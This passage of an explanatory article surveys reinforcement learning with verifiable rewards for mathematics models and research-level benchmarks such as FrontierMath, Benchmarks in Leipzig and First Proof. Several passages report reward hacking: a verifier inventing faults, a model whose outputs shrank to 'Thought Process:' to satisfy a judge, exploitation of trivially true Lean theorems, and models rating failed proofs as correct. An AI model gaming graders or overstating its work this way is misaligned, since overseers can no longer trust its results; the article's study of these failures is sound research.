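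A random reward can strengthen a model's existing habits because the training algorithm, to keep updates small, caps how much one step can raise the probability of a word. If the cap is 20%, a word with probability 0.05 can rise only to 0.06, but a word with probability 0.9 is unaffected because it reaches 1 after an increase of just 11%. Random increases and decreases in probability then no longer cancel out, and the model becomes more likely to write what it already tends to write. The 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* adopts this explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues instead that capped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the model's output is.

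Contamination is the other main possible explanation. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that the training switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. Wu and colleagues, who had found that Qwen could recite much of MATH-500, repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards improved the model steadily, random rewards gave unstable and marginal gains, and inverted rewards made its performance collapse. This makes contamination a good explanation for much of the MATH-500 result, though code reasoning may also be less useful for arithmetic.

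The starting score is also disputed. In a critique of this and similar papers, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the reported baselines with the same models' scores under standard prompts. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the paper, puts the model's proper starting score at 64.3%. From that baseline, correct rewards added 14.2 points and random rewards added 6.5, while the model trained on format alone ended slightly below 64.3%. The gain from random rewards is then less than half the gain from correct rewards, down from about three-quarters.

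Gupta and Joshi consider the cause unresolved, and *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) complicates any explanation specific to Qwen. It gave an OLMo model random rewards on prompts made of random tokens, with no problem to solve. The results differed sharply depending on whether the prompts also included an instruction to solve a math problem. The paper suggests that such training can make a skill easier to use if the prompt already calls it up. Whatever the mechanism, a higher score on an old benchmark after reinforcement learning is poor evidence that a small model has learned to reason better.

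### New abilities or likelier answers

Correct rewards could also work mainly by making existing skills easier to use. Training would then raise pass@1, but the trained model would solve no problem that the base model couldn't solve in enough attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing models' pass@k before and after RLVR at large values of k.

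Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@256, as an example with two problems shows. Suppose the base model solves the first in 30% of its attempts and the second in 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and zero. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%. But in 256 attempts the base model almost certainly solves both problems at least once, while the trained model solves only the first, so pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

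On every benchmark tested, the trained models solved more problems than the base models when allowed few attempts per problem (small k), but the base models overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. In another run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) steadily fell. On AIME 2024, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model could.

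Lucky guesses are a serious concern when k is large. Randomly guessing whole numbers from 0 to 999 gives a 23% chance of hitting an AIME answer within 256 tries. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. They found at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 GSM8K problems and five of six AIME 2024 problems. The AIME sample is tiny, but the curves also crossed in programming, where passing all the tests by luck is almost impossible.

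They also found that distillation, in which a model imitates a stronger model's solutions, raised the whole curve above the base model's. This contrast suggests the small models could learn more than they did from RLVR.

RLVR struggles with solutions a model rarely finds because the usual algorithm learns by comparing several attempts at the same problem, and a group in which every attempt fails provides no training signal. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, 85% of its groups of eight attempts contain no success. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that models lose ability on such borderline problems, where training can commit the model to a wrong approach before it finds a rare correct solution.

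*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) disputes the conclusion that RLVR adds nothing. It follows individual problems through training and finds that the model became able to solve some problems it had failed in 256 attempts but lost the ability to solve others, and that the losses increasingly hid the gains. In a second experiment, the researchers updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and pass@256 rose above the base model's. Updates on problems that the model already solved more often could lower pass@256. The lost coverage seems to come largely from training on easy problems for too long.

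The most direct evidence that training can extend the range of problems a model can solve comes from training without any mathematics. Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on logic puzzles such as Bridges and Galaxies, then tested it on OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 difficult olympiad problems. Imitating a stronger model's puzzle solutions raised pass@32, the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts, from 16% to 23%. Reinforcement learning raised it to 29%, and a version with a bonus for unusual correct solutions reached 36%. These gains can't come from practising mathematics after pretraining, although the model already knew the relevant mathematics. Chance could explain the step from 23% to 29%, which is only six problems, but it is a less likely explanation for the full rise of 20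 points.

Maniparambil and colleagues also found that ordinary reinforcement learning made the model calculate and check in longer chains. But on the olympiad problems, the model proposed tentative ideas 70% less often and abandoned failing approaches 80% less often. The bonus restored much of both behaviors. Losing them does more harm on research problems than on contest problems, because the first approach to a research problem is less likely to work.

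Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) probably both teaches models new solutions and makes known ones more likely, though small-scale runs so far have mostly done the latter. That is still valuable, because a mathematician can't use a correct proof that appears once in 256 attempts without a way to find it among the other 255. Pass@256 measures what a model could do with a perfect checker, which is rarely available for open problems.

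### Three kinds of generalisation

Pass@k shows whether a model solves more problems but not what kind they are. Sun, Hu and colleagues designed OMEGA to separate three ways a new problem can differ from the training problems.

- Exploratory problems need the same method on a larger case. A model that has practised counting rectangles in an octagon has to count them in a dodecagon.
- Compositional problems need two methods that the model has learned separately. After practising greatest common divisors of whole numbers and roots of polynomials, it has to find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. These factor as (x³ − 1)(x² + 1) and (x² − 4)(x² + 1), so the answer is x² + 1.
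- Transformative problems look familiar, but the practised method is hopelessly slow. In training, the model counts five-letter words made from three c's, two a's and two t's by going through cases, which gives 130. In the test, it has n − 1 copies of each of three letters and must count the words of length n. The quick way is to count all 3ⁿ words and subtract the three that repeat a single letter.

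The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 problems per setting with an outcome reward. Exploratory generalisation was good in some areas. On a family of logic puzzles, accuracy rose by 61 points at the difficulty used in training and by 53 points on harder puzzles. In geometry, the corresponding gains were 31 and 8 points. The benefit faded as problems moved further beyond the training difficulty. On greatest common divisors of large numbers, accuracy at the fifth level of difficulty stayed at 3% even after the model had trained on the first four.

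The model mostly failed to combine skills. It often scored above 69% on the separate skills, but in most settings its accuracy on problems that combined them rose by about 6 points or less. Accuracy on transformative problems stayed near zero. In one case, training lowered the model's accuracy on unconventional matrix problems from 70% to 40% while raising it by 56 points on conventional ones, most likely because the reward had reinforced its use of the standard method.

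The near-zero transformative scores are weaker evidence than they seem. A test problem that needs a new idea is usually also harder, and the factor s(1 − s) makes learning very slow when a model hardly ever uses the right method. A thousand practice problems that all reward another method don't train the model to start using the right one. The fall on matrix problems is better evidence, since the model could already solve most of them, but it comes from a single setting.

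These were also small models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family, and few go beyond 32 billion parameters. Researchers outside the laboratories can usually test frontier models only as finished products. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (Hasan, Jain and Samin, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 this way on 57 olympiad proof problems, 35 of them from 2026 contests. When given a sketch of the strategy in at most 25 words, the model wrote an acceptable proof in 162 of 171 runs within the first block of computation. So when it fails without help, it's usually because it hasn't found a strategy. This fits OMEGA's finding that training improves the use of known methods more than the discovery of new ones. However, a well-chosen 25-word hint can remove most of a problem's difficulty.

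### Rewarding valid proofs

DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, tried proof rewards on a far larger model in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025). The team started with 17,503 contest problems that ask for proofs. Experts scored a sample of model-written proofs 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor errors, and 0 for fatally flawed. The team then trained a verifier, a model that lists a proof's faults and predicts its score without seeing a reference solution.

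The verifier also had a shortcut, since it could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score while listing faults that did not exist. The researchers therefore trained a second model to check whether the listed faults exist and justify the score. After they added this check to the reward, the average quality of the verifier's reports, as scored by the second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

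The proof-writing model has to supply a proof and an assessment of it. If the output has the required format, its reward is

R = 0.76·(proof score) + 0.24·(accuracy of the self-assigned score)·(quality of the assessment)

A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment receives a reward of 1. A worthless proof receives 0.24 if the self-assessment identifies the faults and explains them well, and 0 if it gives the proof full marks. A proof worth 0.5 receives 0.62 with an accurate self-assessment and at most 0.50 with an inflated one. These rewards are meant to discourage the model from presenting failed proofs as complete. Before this training, it tended to rate its proofs as correct even when the verifier easily found errors.

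With heavy computation, the finished model solved five of the six problems at IMO 2025 and scored 118 of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the highest human score was 90. For each problem, it first wrote 64 proofs and 64 assessments of each, then refined the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. Human experts graded the final proofs, so the scores don't depend on the model's own verifier. But both contests took place before the model's release in November 2025, so its training data may have included the problems or their solutions. Without a matching model trained with outcome rewards, we also can't tell how much the proof reward improved the scores.

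SU-01 gives a clearer view, because Li and colleagues measured the model after each stage of training. It has 30 billion parameters, and its training went as follows:

1. It imitated 338,000 solutions, checks and repairs, most of them in mathematics, written by a larger DeepSeek model.
2. It practised on the 8,967 checkable problems with an outcome reward.
3. It practised on all the problems with a reward for valid proofs. DeepSeekMath-V2 judged the mathematics, and the training also included repairs of failed proofs and replays of rare successes.
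4. At test time, a harness let it check and revise its drafts repeatedly.

The table gives the model's scores, in percent, on the short-answer and proof problems in IMO-Bench.

| After | Short answers | Basic proofs | Advanced proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 69.2 | 33.8 | 6.2 |
| Imitation | 59.8 | 57.6 | 14.8 |
| Outcome reward | 77.2 | 76.7 | 25.2 |
| Proof reward | 77.5 | 77.1 | 38.1 |
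| Harness | not given | 91.0 | 49.5 |

The outcome reward improved SU-01's proofs as well as its answers, which counts against the simplest reading of the toy model. SU-01 had already learned by imitation to write out and check its arguments, so its sound method may have become more reliable than its shortcuts. The order of training may therefore matter, because an outcome reward may do less harm to a model that already reasons carefully.

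With the proof reward, scores then rose 12.9 points on the advanced proofs and barely changed on short answers. A benchmark of final answers would not have shown this progress. The third stage also included more training, repairs and replays, and Li and colleagues report no comparison run that continued with the outcome reward, so the proof reward may not account for the whole gain. SU-01 scored 21 points at IMO 2025 without the harness and 35 with it.

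Rewarding proofs also allows training on the 16,287 problems that an outcome reward can't use, but the model can learn to exploit the grader. Li and colleagues anticipated this and replaced responses that contained stray formatting marks or heavy repetition before grading. Gupta and Joshi describe a run without protection in which the model learned that its judge approved responses that merely opened like a solution, and 94% of its outputs shrank to the words "Thought Process:".

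### Reasoning that another model can finish

*Beyond Correctness* (Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning with transferable reward (RLTR), a method meant to reward good reasoning without grading it. RLTR cuts the model's solution off at a random point between 30% and 90% of its length, and a second, smaller model continues from there. The first model receives a reward of 1 if the second reaches the right answer, plus 0.1 if its own answer is right and a small reward for correct formatting. If the first model reaches the right answer by a lucky guess after a muddled argument, the second model has little to work with.

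They compared RLTR with ordinary RLVR on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The majority columns give the accuracy of the most common answer among 64 attempts.

| Benchmark | Single attempt, RLVR | Single attempt, RLTR | Majority, RLVR | Majority, RLTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 76.2 | 77.0 | 82.2 | 84.2 |
| GSM8K | 89.4 | 92.0 | 92.9 | 94.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 11.6 | 14.8 | 18.9 | 21.1 |
| AMC 2023 | 52.8 | 53.5 | 61.7 | 67.5 |

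RLTR scores higher in every comparison, but mostly by a small margin. The gain in the AIME majority score is less than one problem out of 30. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, RLVR left the majority score slightly below the untrained model's, while RLTR did not. This drop is a milder form of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found.

In RLTR, a solution cut at 90% may already contain the answer, which the second model can copy regardless of how the first model reached it. The answers became more consistent, but nobody graded the reasoning, so it is unclear whether the arguments became sounder. RLTR also needs a stored answer, so it can't be used on problems that were excluded for lacking one.

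### Proofs checked in Lean

Rewarding a model only for proofs that Lean accepts comes close to the perfect grader in the toy model, because a guess without a proof gets no reward. It also makes it possible to train on some of the problems that final-answer grading leaves out. For example, a model can get a reward for a counterexample by using it to prove that the original claim is false, and any correct counterexample will do.

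The weak point is then the translation from ordinary mathematics into Lean. If a mistranslated theorem assumes that x is a natural number with x + 1 = 0, no such x exists, so a model can give a valid but worthless proof of any claim about x. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that reported 4,833 faults in five Lean benchmarks. Some made theorems trivially true, which inflates scores, and others made them impossible to prove. A model trained to maximize reward will tend to find the first kind.

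Lean can help even when a model trains on problems with final answers. In one experiment in the survey, researchers without an answer key took the model's most common answer to each problem and used it for training only if a Lean proof confirmed it. Across nine benchmarks, one model trained this way averaged 35.40%, compared with 35.56% for training on the true answers. A developer can therefore do without stored answers if the problems can be stated in Lean. The method does not extend to proposing definitions or conjectures, because Lean can check whether a definition is well formed but not whether it is useful.

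## Research-level questions with a known final answer

Since 2024, several groups have built benchmarks from questions that draw on research mathematics but have answers a program can check. These benchmarks are scored like the AIME but require advanced techniques instead of school ones, so a model that has learned only contest tricks should do badly on them.

### How FrontierMath works

FrontierMath, which Epoch AI created with more than 60 mathematicians, is the best known of these benchmarks. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) say in *FrontierMath* that a typical problem takes a specialist hours or days. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who looked at some of the harder problems, said they seemed "at a different level of difficulty from IMO problems."

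Every problem is unpublished, and its answer is usually a large whole number or a more complicated object such as a matrix or a formula. Reviewers check that a solver who skips the mathematics has less than a 1% chance of guessing the answer. The model can run Python while it works. At the end it submits a short program that returns its answer, and a script checks that answer against the stored one, but the reasoning is not graded.

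The original set had 350 problems. The 300 in Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate exercises to problems for an advanced graduate student. The other 50, in Tier 4, are at research level, and Epoch asked that tier's contributors for problems that test a technique from their own research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts about a quarter of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 at the level of the IMO, so a model could in principle score about 25% on those tiers without solving anything harder than an olympiad problem.

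### From 2% to 98%

None of the six models that Epoch tested at FrontierMath's launch in November 2024 solved more than 2% of the problems. A month later, OpenAI announced a score of 25% for o3. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* reported that Epoch got a lower score when it tested the released model in April 2025. OpenAI may have used a stronger harness or more computation. It also tested o3 on 180 problems, while Epoch used 290, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. The best single run on Tiers 1 to 3 had reached 29% by October 2025.

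Scores on Tier 4 started lower. Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, reports a best score of 6.3% in July 2025, or three of 48 problems. GPT-5 Pro reached 13% that autumn, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

Scores then rose quickly. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 50% of Tiers 1 to 3 and 38% of Tier 4 in early 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that in June Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4 of a revised version of the benchmark. In September OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 97.6% on the revised Tier 4, which means the model missed one of the tier's 41 private problems.

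### OpenAI's access to the problems

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath. It owns the 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and can see all of their statements and most of their solutions. Epoch admits in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that many of the contributing mathematicians did not know about this arrangement. Epoch's contract required OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding, which Epoch received only shortly before the o3 announcement.

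Epoch AI withholds the solutions to some FrontierMath problems to check whether access to solutions improves results. In Tier 4, it also withholds the statements of those problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares GPT-5.4 Pro's results on problems with and without withheld solutions.

| | Problems whose solutions OpenAI has | Score | Held-out problems | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
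| Tiers 1 to 3 | 237 | 52% | 53 | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 28 | 25% | 20 | 55% |

If OpenAI had trained the model on the solutions, the model should have done better in the left-hand group in both comparisons, but in Tier 4 it did much worse. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. However, the margin of error on the ten-point gap in Tiers 1 to 3 is about 15 points, so the test could miss a moderate advantage. OpenAI also has the statements of the 53 held-out problems in those tiers and could have practised on similar ones.

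Anthropic's results are more reassuring because the company has no access to the private problems. In OpenAI's own comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 87.8% on the revised Tier 4, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0%. A model can therefore reach 87.8% without its developer having access to the problems, however much access may have helped OpenAI's model.

### An audit and a ceiling that gave way

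FrontierMath had far more errors than its launch reviews suggested. Second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about one problem in 20. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags looked valid. Human reviewers then went through the set. The version of 12 June corrects 135 problems and drops 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

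The errors probably lasted because the problems were kept secret. Hundreds of contestants work through every olympiad problem, and they complain if it is wrong. Only a few reviewers saw each FrontierMath problem, and checking an answer that takes an expert days to derive can also take days. Errors of this kind mostly lower scores. Several models had correctly answered one public problem as written, but its statement was faulty, and a correct answer to a faulty statement is marked wrong if the stored answer is for the question the writer intended.

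The audit also changes the meaning of an estimate from October 2025. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), Greg Burnham asked how many problems in Tiers 1 to 3 the models of the time could solve with enough attempts. GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in one run, 39% at least once in four runs, 45% in 16 and 46% in 32. Burnham gave it 100 more attempts at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and it solved none. Across 127 pooled runs, many models together solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%. Burnham extrapolated the shrinking gains and estimated a ceiling of 70%.

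Burnham allowed for errors in 10% of the problems and concluded that about 20% were beyond the models. But Epoch later corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in those tiers, or 43%. Some of the problems that seemed beyond the models must have been unsolvable as written or stored with wrong answers. The ceiling therefore reflected the benchmark's errors as well as the models' limits, and nobody has published how much each contributed.

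For Tiers 1 to 3, we can't tell from the totals whether Claude Fable 5 did so much better because it was stronger at mathematics or because Epoch had corrected the test. Its score of 87% on the revised private set is about 248 problems, 83 more than any model had solved by October. That increase is smaller than the number of problems Epoch had corrected, which was 123.

The evidence is clearer for Tier 4, where a good part of the rise since October 2025 was real and not a result of Epoch's corrections to the problems. By that month, all models together had solved nine Tier 4 problems. Claude Fable 5 later solved 36. In between, Epoch corrected at most 14 Tier 4 problems, two in January and 12 in June. Even if the 36 include all nine solved earlier and all 14 corrected ones, at least 13 are uncorrected problems that no model had solved by October 2025.

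### Benchmarks in Leipzig

FrontierMath's problems are secret, so outsiders can't judge how hard they are. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, publishes its 100 questions. Forty-nine mathematicians wrote them between April and mid-May 2026, mostly at a three-day workshop at the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences in Leipzig. The most common subjects are algebraic geometry and combinatorics.

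Each question had to rest on published research and have a single answer that is hard to guess. A contributor could submit a question only if at most three of five leading models got it right. One of the shorter questions asks for the number of arrangements of the numbers 1 to 20 in which exactly 30 pairs are out of order and no four entries, read from left to right, have the relative sizes 1324 or 2314. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements of the 20 numbers in total, too many to list, so the solver has to find some structure in the problem.

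Stump and colleagues tested the questions in three stages and added a fourth in September.

| Date (2026) | Models | Attempts per question | Solved by the best model | Still unsolved by any model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May | Ten | 1 | 44 | 41 |
| 22 May | Three of the leading ones | 20 | 75 | 16 |
| 2 June | GPT-5.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Deep Think | 3 | 88 | 2 |
| 28 September | Seven newer ones, two of them in two modes | 1 | 91 | 1 |

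The fall from 41 to 2 took three weeks, so new research in AI had little to do with it. It came from more attempts and from models that think for longer. GPT-5.5 Pro could also search the web and run code, which the models in the first stage could not. The first-stage scores were probably a little low, because contributors often rewrote a question after seeing the models' replies, and that favours questions a model happened to get wrong. GPT-5.5, for example, solved 44 in the first stage but was right in 52% of its later runs.

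The September result needs more caution because the questions had been public since June, before any of the newer models came out. Stump and colleagues say that models will improve on this collection for reasons unrelated to mathematical ability, and may already have done so. Tools also affect scores a great deal. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90 questions with code and 68 without, although it ran at a higher effort setting with code.

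This set had errors too. An AI review flagged 16 possible problems, which led to 12 revisions and the removal of three questions. The contributors later corrected four more answers, three of them to the answer GPT-5.5 Pro had given. So when an expert and a model disagree on a question like these, the expert's answer can no longer be assumed correct.

### Questions drawn from papers

Experts who write benchmark questions try to make them hard, but most of the mathematics in a research paper isn't that hard. *RealMath* (Zhang, Petrui and colleagues, 2025) tests models on ordinary theorems from recent papers. A language model picked out theorems with one exact answer, turned each into a question, and discarded the trivial ones. The model under test reads the paper up to the theorem and then must supply the answer.

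In one batch of papers, this process turned 280 of 14,747 theorems into usable questions, or fewer than one in 50. Only 407 of the theorems had a single exact answer. The process excludes inequalities, because a weaker bound is also true, and most theorems that only establish that something exists. Number theory and combinatorics each account for more than a fifth of the questions.

One theorem that survived gives the number of triangles (sets of three mutually connected points) in a Peisert graph as q(q − 1)(q − 5)/48. A Peisert graph is a type of network whose number of points, q, is an even power of a prime that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4. The smallest have 9, 49, 81 and 121 points, and a computer can count their triangles directly, getting 6, 2,156, 10,260 and 35,090. Anyone who guesses that the formula is a cubic polynomial can work it out from these four counts, because a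 cubic has four coefficients. The paper's contribution was a proof that the formula holds for every q, but answering the question doesn't require that proof.

OpenAI's o3 answered 49.1% of the questions from mathematics papers correctly. It got 97.5% of the easy ones right but only 27.9% of the hard ones. Some of that drop is expected, because Zhang and colleagues graded difficulty by how well older models had done. They found no sign of memorisation, as three older models did better on papers from after their training than on papers from 2022.

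These scores were far higher than the same generation of models achieved on FrontierMath. They suggest that models in 2025 could already help with many routine facts that come up in research, at least when the fact is a formula.

### The puzzle of 2025

In early 2025, o3-mini scored higher on research-level questions with a known final answer than on school-level proofs. OpenAI reported that the model, using Python, solved 32% of FrontierMath, while Epoch measured 11%. On the 2025 USAMO, human judges gave it 0.9 points out of 42, or about 2%. Even the lower FrontierMath figure is odd beside that score, because a graduate student who could solve a tenth of FrontierMath would surely get more than 2% on a contest for teenagers.

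Epoch AI asked 14 mathematicians to read the model's unedited reasoning on 29 FrontierMath problems, 13 of which it had answered correctly. The mathematicians agreed that it was extremely knowledgeable, and on about two-thirds of the problems they rated it at least three out of five for bringing in relevant results. They were much less impressed by its creativity. One said it had a few favourite ideas and made no real progress once those ran out.

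The model also skipped proofs. In one case it reached a correct conjecture by informal reasoning, then used the conjecture to get the right answer without trying to prove it. Epoch found shortcuts like this in a substantial minority of the correct solutions, so making the answers "guessproof" had not prevented them.

Guessing is only part of the explanation, though, because in most of the 13 correct solutions the model solved the problem as its author intended. The rest is probably that the two kinds of problem are hard for different reasons. FrontierMath problems are hard for people largely because few people know the theory, but a model has been trained on it. A USAMO problem needs almost no theory but does need an idea. One of the mathematicians suggested that an olympiad problem for eighth-graders might be harder for AI than counting the points on a hyperelliptic curve over a large finite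 field, which has known methods. The model could also use Python on FrontierMath, which helps with such a count but does little for a proof.

*IMProofBench* (2025) scores both final answers and complete proofs on mathematics of roughly the same level. On its research-level problems, Grok 4 had the best final-answer score, at 52%, while GPT-5 had the best result for complete proofs, at 22%. The gap is smaller than o3-mini's, as one would expect if subject matter explains some of the mismatch. However, the final-answer questions are parts of larger problems and may be easier, which makes the comparison less reliable.

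A correct numerical answer was therefore a poor proxy for understanding in 2025. It showed that a model could find and apply the right theory, but it was weak evidence that the model could justify its steps or solve a problem where theory didn't help.

Both kinds of score have since risen to about 98%. GPT-5.5 reached 98.2% on the 2026 USAMO, and GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% on Tier 4. Models trained on checkable answers can therefore learn to write proofs, but this doesn't show that answer scores are a good proxy for proof ability. Proof scores may have risen because developers began to reward proofs directly, and two tests can't differ much when scores on both are near the maximum. The gap may remain on harder material. GPT-5.5 got 52% of its Leipzig runs right but found only 18.1% of the research proofs in TCSAlgBench, although the two benchmarks cover different fields.

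### Many attempts, and answers somebody already knows

FrontierMath's 1% limit on the chance of guessing an answer applies to a single attempt. A solver with a fresh 1% chance each time would guess the answer within 32 attempts 28% of the time. Most of the answers must be much harder to guess than that, since Burnham's 1,000 extra attempts at unsolved problems produced no answers that were correct by luck. The Leipzig questions are easier to guess. Stump and colleagues found that several had only a few possible answers, and random guessing among ten candidates would succeed within 20 attempts 88% of the time.

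Even without guessing, the number of attempts can change which model looks better. In the second Leipzig stage, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 44 questions at least once and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 40, but Gemini was right in 20% of its runs and Claude in 15%. Claude solved 19 of those 44 questions in three or fewer of its 20 attempts. A mathematician without the answer key could hardly tell those correct answers from the wrong ones.

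Repeated attempts can solve questions that a stronger model misses. In May, weaker models with 20 attempts each solved two of the four questions that no model solved in September.

A stored answer also means that somebody has already solved the problem, usually with published methods. Near-perfect scores on such questions are good evidence that contest gains extended beyond school mathematics, and that models can now apply much of the published literature. *OEIS Open* (2026) argues that only unsolved problems can show whether AI pushes a field forward. Stump and colleagues conclude that exercises based on published research have reached their limits as a test of the best models. GPT-6 Astra, which missed one problem in Tier 4, solved 3% of the 68 open problems in Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*.

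## Unpublished research problems judged by referees

A lemma that a mathematician has proved but not yet published is a nearly ideal test problem, because it came up in real research, a proof exists, and no model can have been trained on that proof. Four mathematicians, Mohammed Abouzaid, Nikhil Srivastava, Rachel Ward and Lauren Williams, lead the First Proof project, which gives such problems to AI systems and has other experts referee the proofs. Nature described the project's June 2026 round as the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. By October the best system had produced passing proofs for nine problems out of ten, but a system built on an open-weight model with strong olympiad scores had produced none.

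### From an open call to a refereed test

The first batch, in February 2026, was an informal trial. The organisers posted ten lemmas online and gave AI companies and the public a week to prove them, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*. Participants ran their own models, so nobody could verify how much people had helped, and the organisers did not grade the proofs. OpenAI's *First Proof?* (2026) presented its models' attempts at all ten. *First Proof* (2026), which introduced the problems, asked readers not to treat the list as a benchmark yet. It also limited the project's aim to the last and best-defined stage of research, when the question and framework are already in place.

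The June batch had much stricter rules. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026, *First Proof Second Batch*) required each contributor to supply a complete proof of at most 8 pages that had never appeared online. They also had contributors agree not to show the problem to any AI system, except through a service that keeps no data, and not to work for AI companies until the end of September. Another expert then checked each human proof.

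The organisers ran every system themselves. Each system received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours and a single attempt, with no human input. It could make unlimited calls to publicly available models, and had to return one written proof of at most 12 pages for each problem.

Thirty experts refereed the proofs in June. The proofs carried animal names, and only the editors knew which system had written each one. At least two referees read each proof, and the editors used their reports to give it one of four verdicts: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. The first two count as a pass.

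Referees chose minor over major revisions if they would trust a competent mathematician to fix the error without checking the fix themselves. A correct proof received minor revisions or better even if it was badly written or lacked citations. A pass therefore means that the mathematics is right or nearly right, but many proofs that passed were not fit to publish.

### Results in June

Four systems took part. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro received one prompt per problem. The other three were university harnesses: ProofCouncil from ETH Zürich and Aarhus, the Moonshot harness from UCLA, and Momus from Princeton. ProofCouncil and Moonshot relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, and Momus on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table counts the editors' verdicts.

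| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Total passed | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 (estimate) |

Howlett gave the best system's score as "six or seven". The referees passed six of ProofCouncil's proofs (see the table). The possible seventh is Problem 6, on which ProofCouncil returned nothing because of repeated errors from OpenAI's servers. Abouzaid and colleagues think it would plausibly have passed, since ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had an essentially flawless proof of that problem and ProofCouncil did at least as well on every other one.

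Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing proof, but no system solved all seven. Moonshot cost 41 times as much as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and passed on the same five problems. ProofCouncil missed one of those five, Problem 6, but passed on Problems 3 and 5, which the other two systems did not.

ProofCouncil's proof for Problem 5 is the best evidence of originality in the batch. The problem concerns a quantity that spreads like heat along a rod under random noise, with an extra push whenever it equals zero. The task is to decide whether it can have more than one long-run statistical equilibrium. The three contributors needed four to five weeks and expertise from different fields to show that it can't. ProofCouncil showed this with a different argument and proved a stronger intermediate result than theirs. All three referees called the proof essentially flawless.

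ChatGPT 5.5 Pro failed on the same problem with a much subtler error than those common in 2025. It quoted a theorem as holding everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere, and the main difficulty of the problem lay in the difference between the two. The referees thought a non-expert would struggle to find the mistake.

Problem 3 shows how much judgement the grading required. Non-negative weights add up to 1, and each is counted independently with probability p. The problem is to find the values of p for which, whatever the weights, the counted total is at least p with probability at least p. The value 0.4 fails. With three weights of 1/3, at least two must be counted for the total to reach 0.4, and the chance of that is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352, which is less than 0.4.

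The contributors could prove the inequality only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. They suspect that proving it for all p up to 1/3 may be about as hard as a well-known conjecture that is almost 40 years old. ProofCouncil missed the link to that conjecture, but it proved the inequality for p = 1/k and for p = 2/k with k at least 6, and found counterexamples for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. Its answer proved a different set of cases from the human solution, but the referees passed it because the mathematics was correct and partly new, which a program comparing answers could not have judged.

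### A proof that carried over and one that didn't

Problem 2 comes from the question of how short a paper strip one unit wide can be if you give it a half twist and join its ends to make a Möbius band. Richard Schwartz, a mathematician at Brown University, published a proof in 2025 that the strip must be longer than √3 units, which settled a conjecture from 1977. The limiting shape is a strip of length √3 folded flat into an equilateral triangle of height 1. The triangle has area 1/√3, a third of the strip's area.

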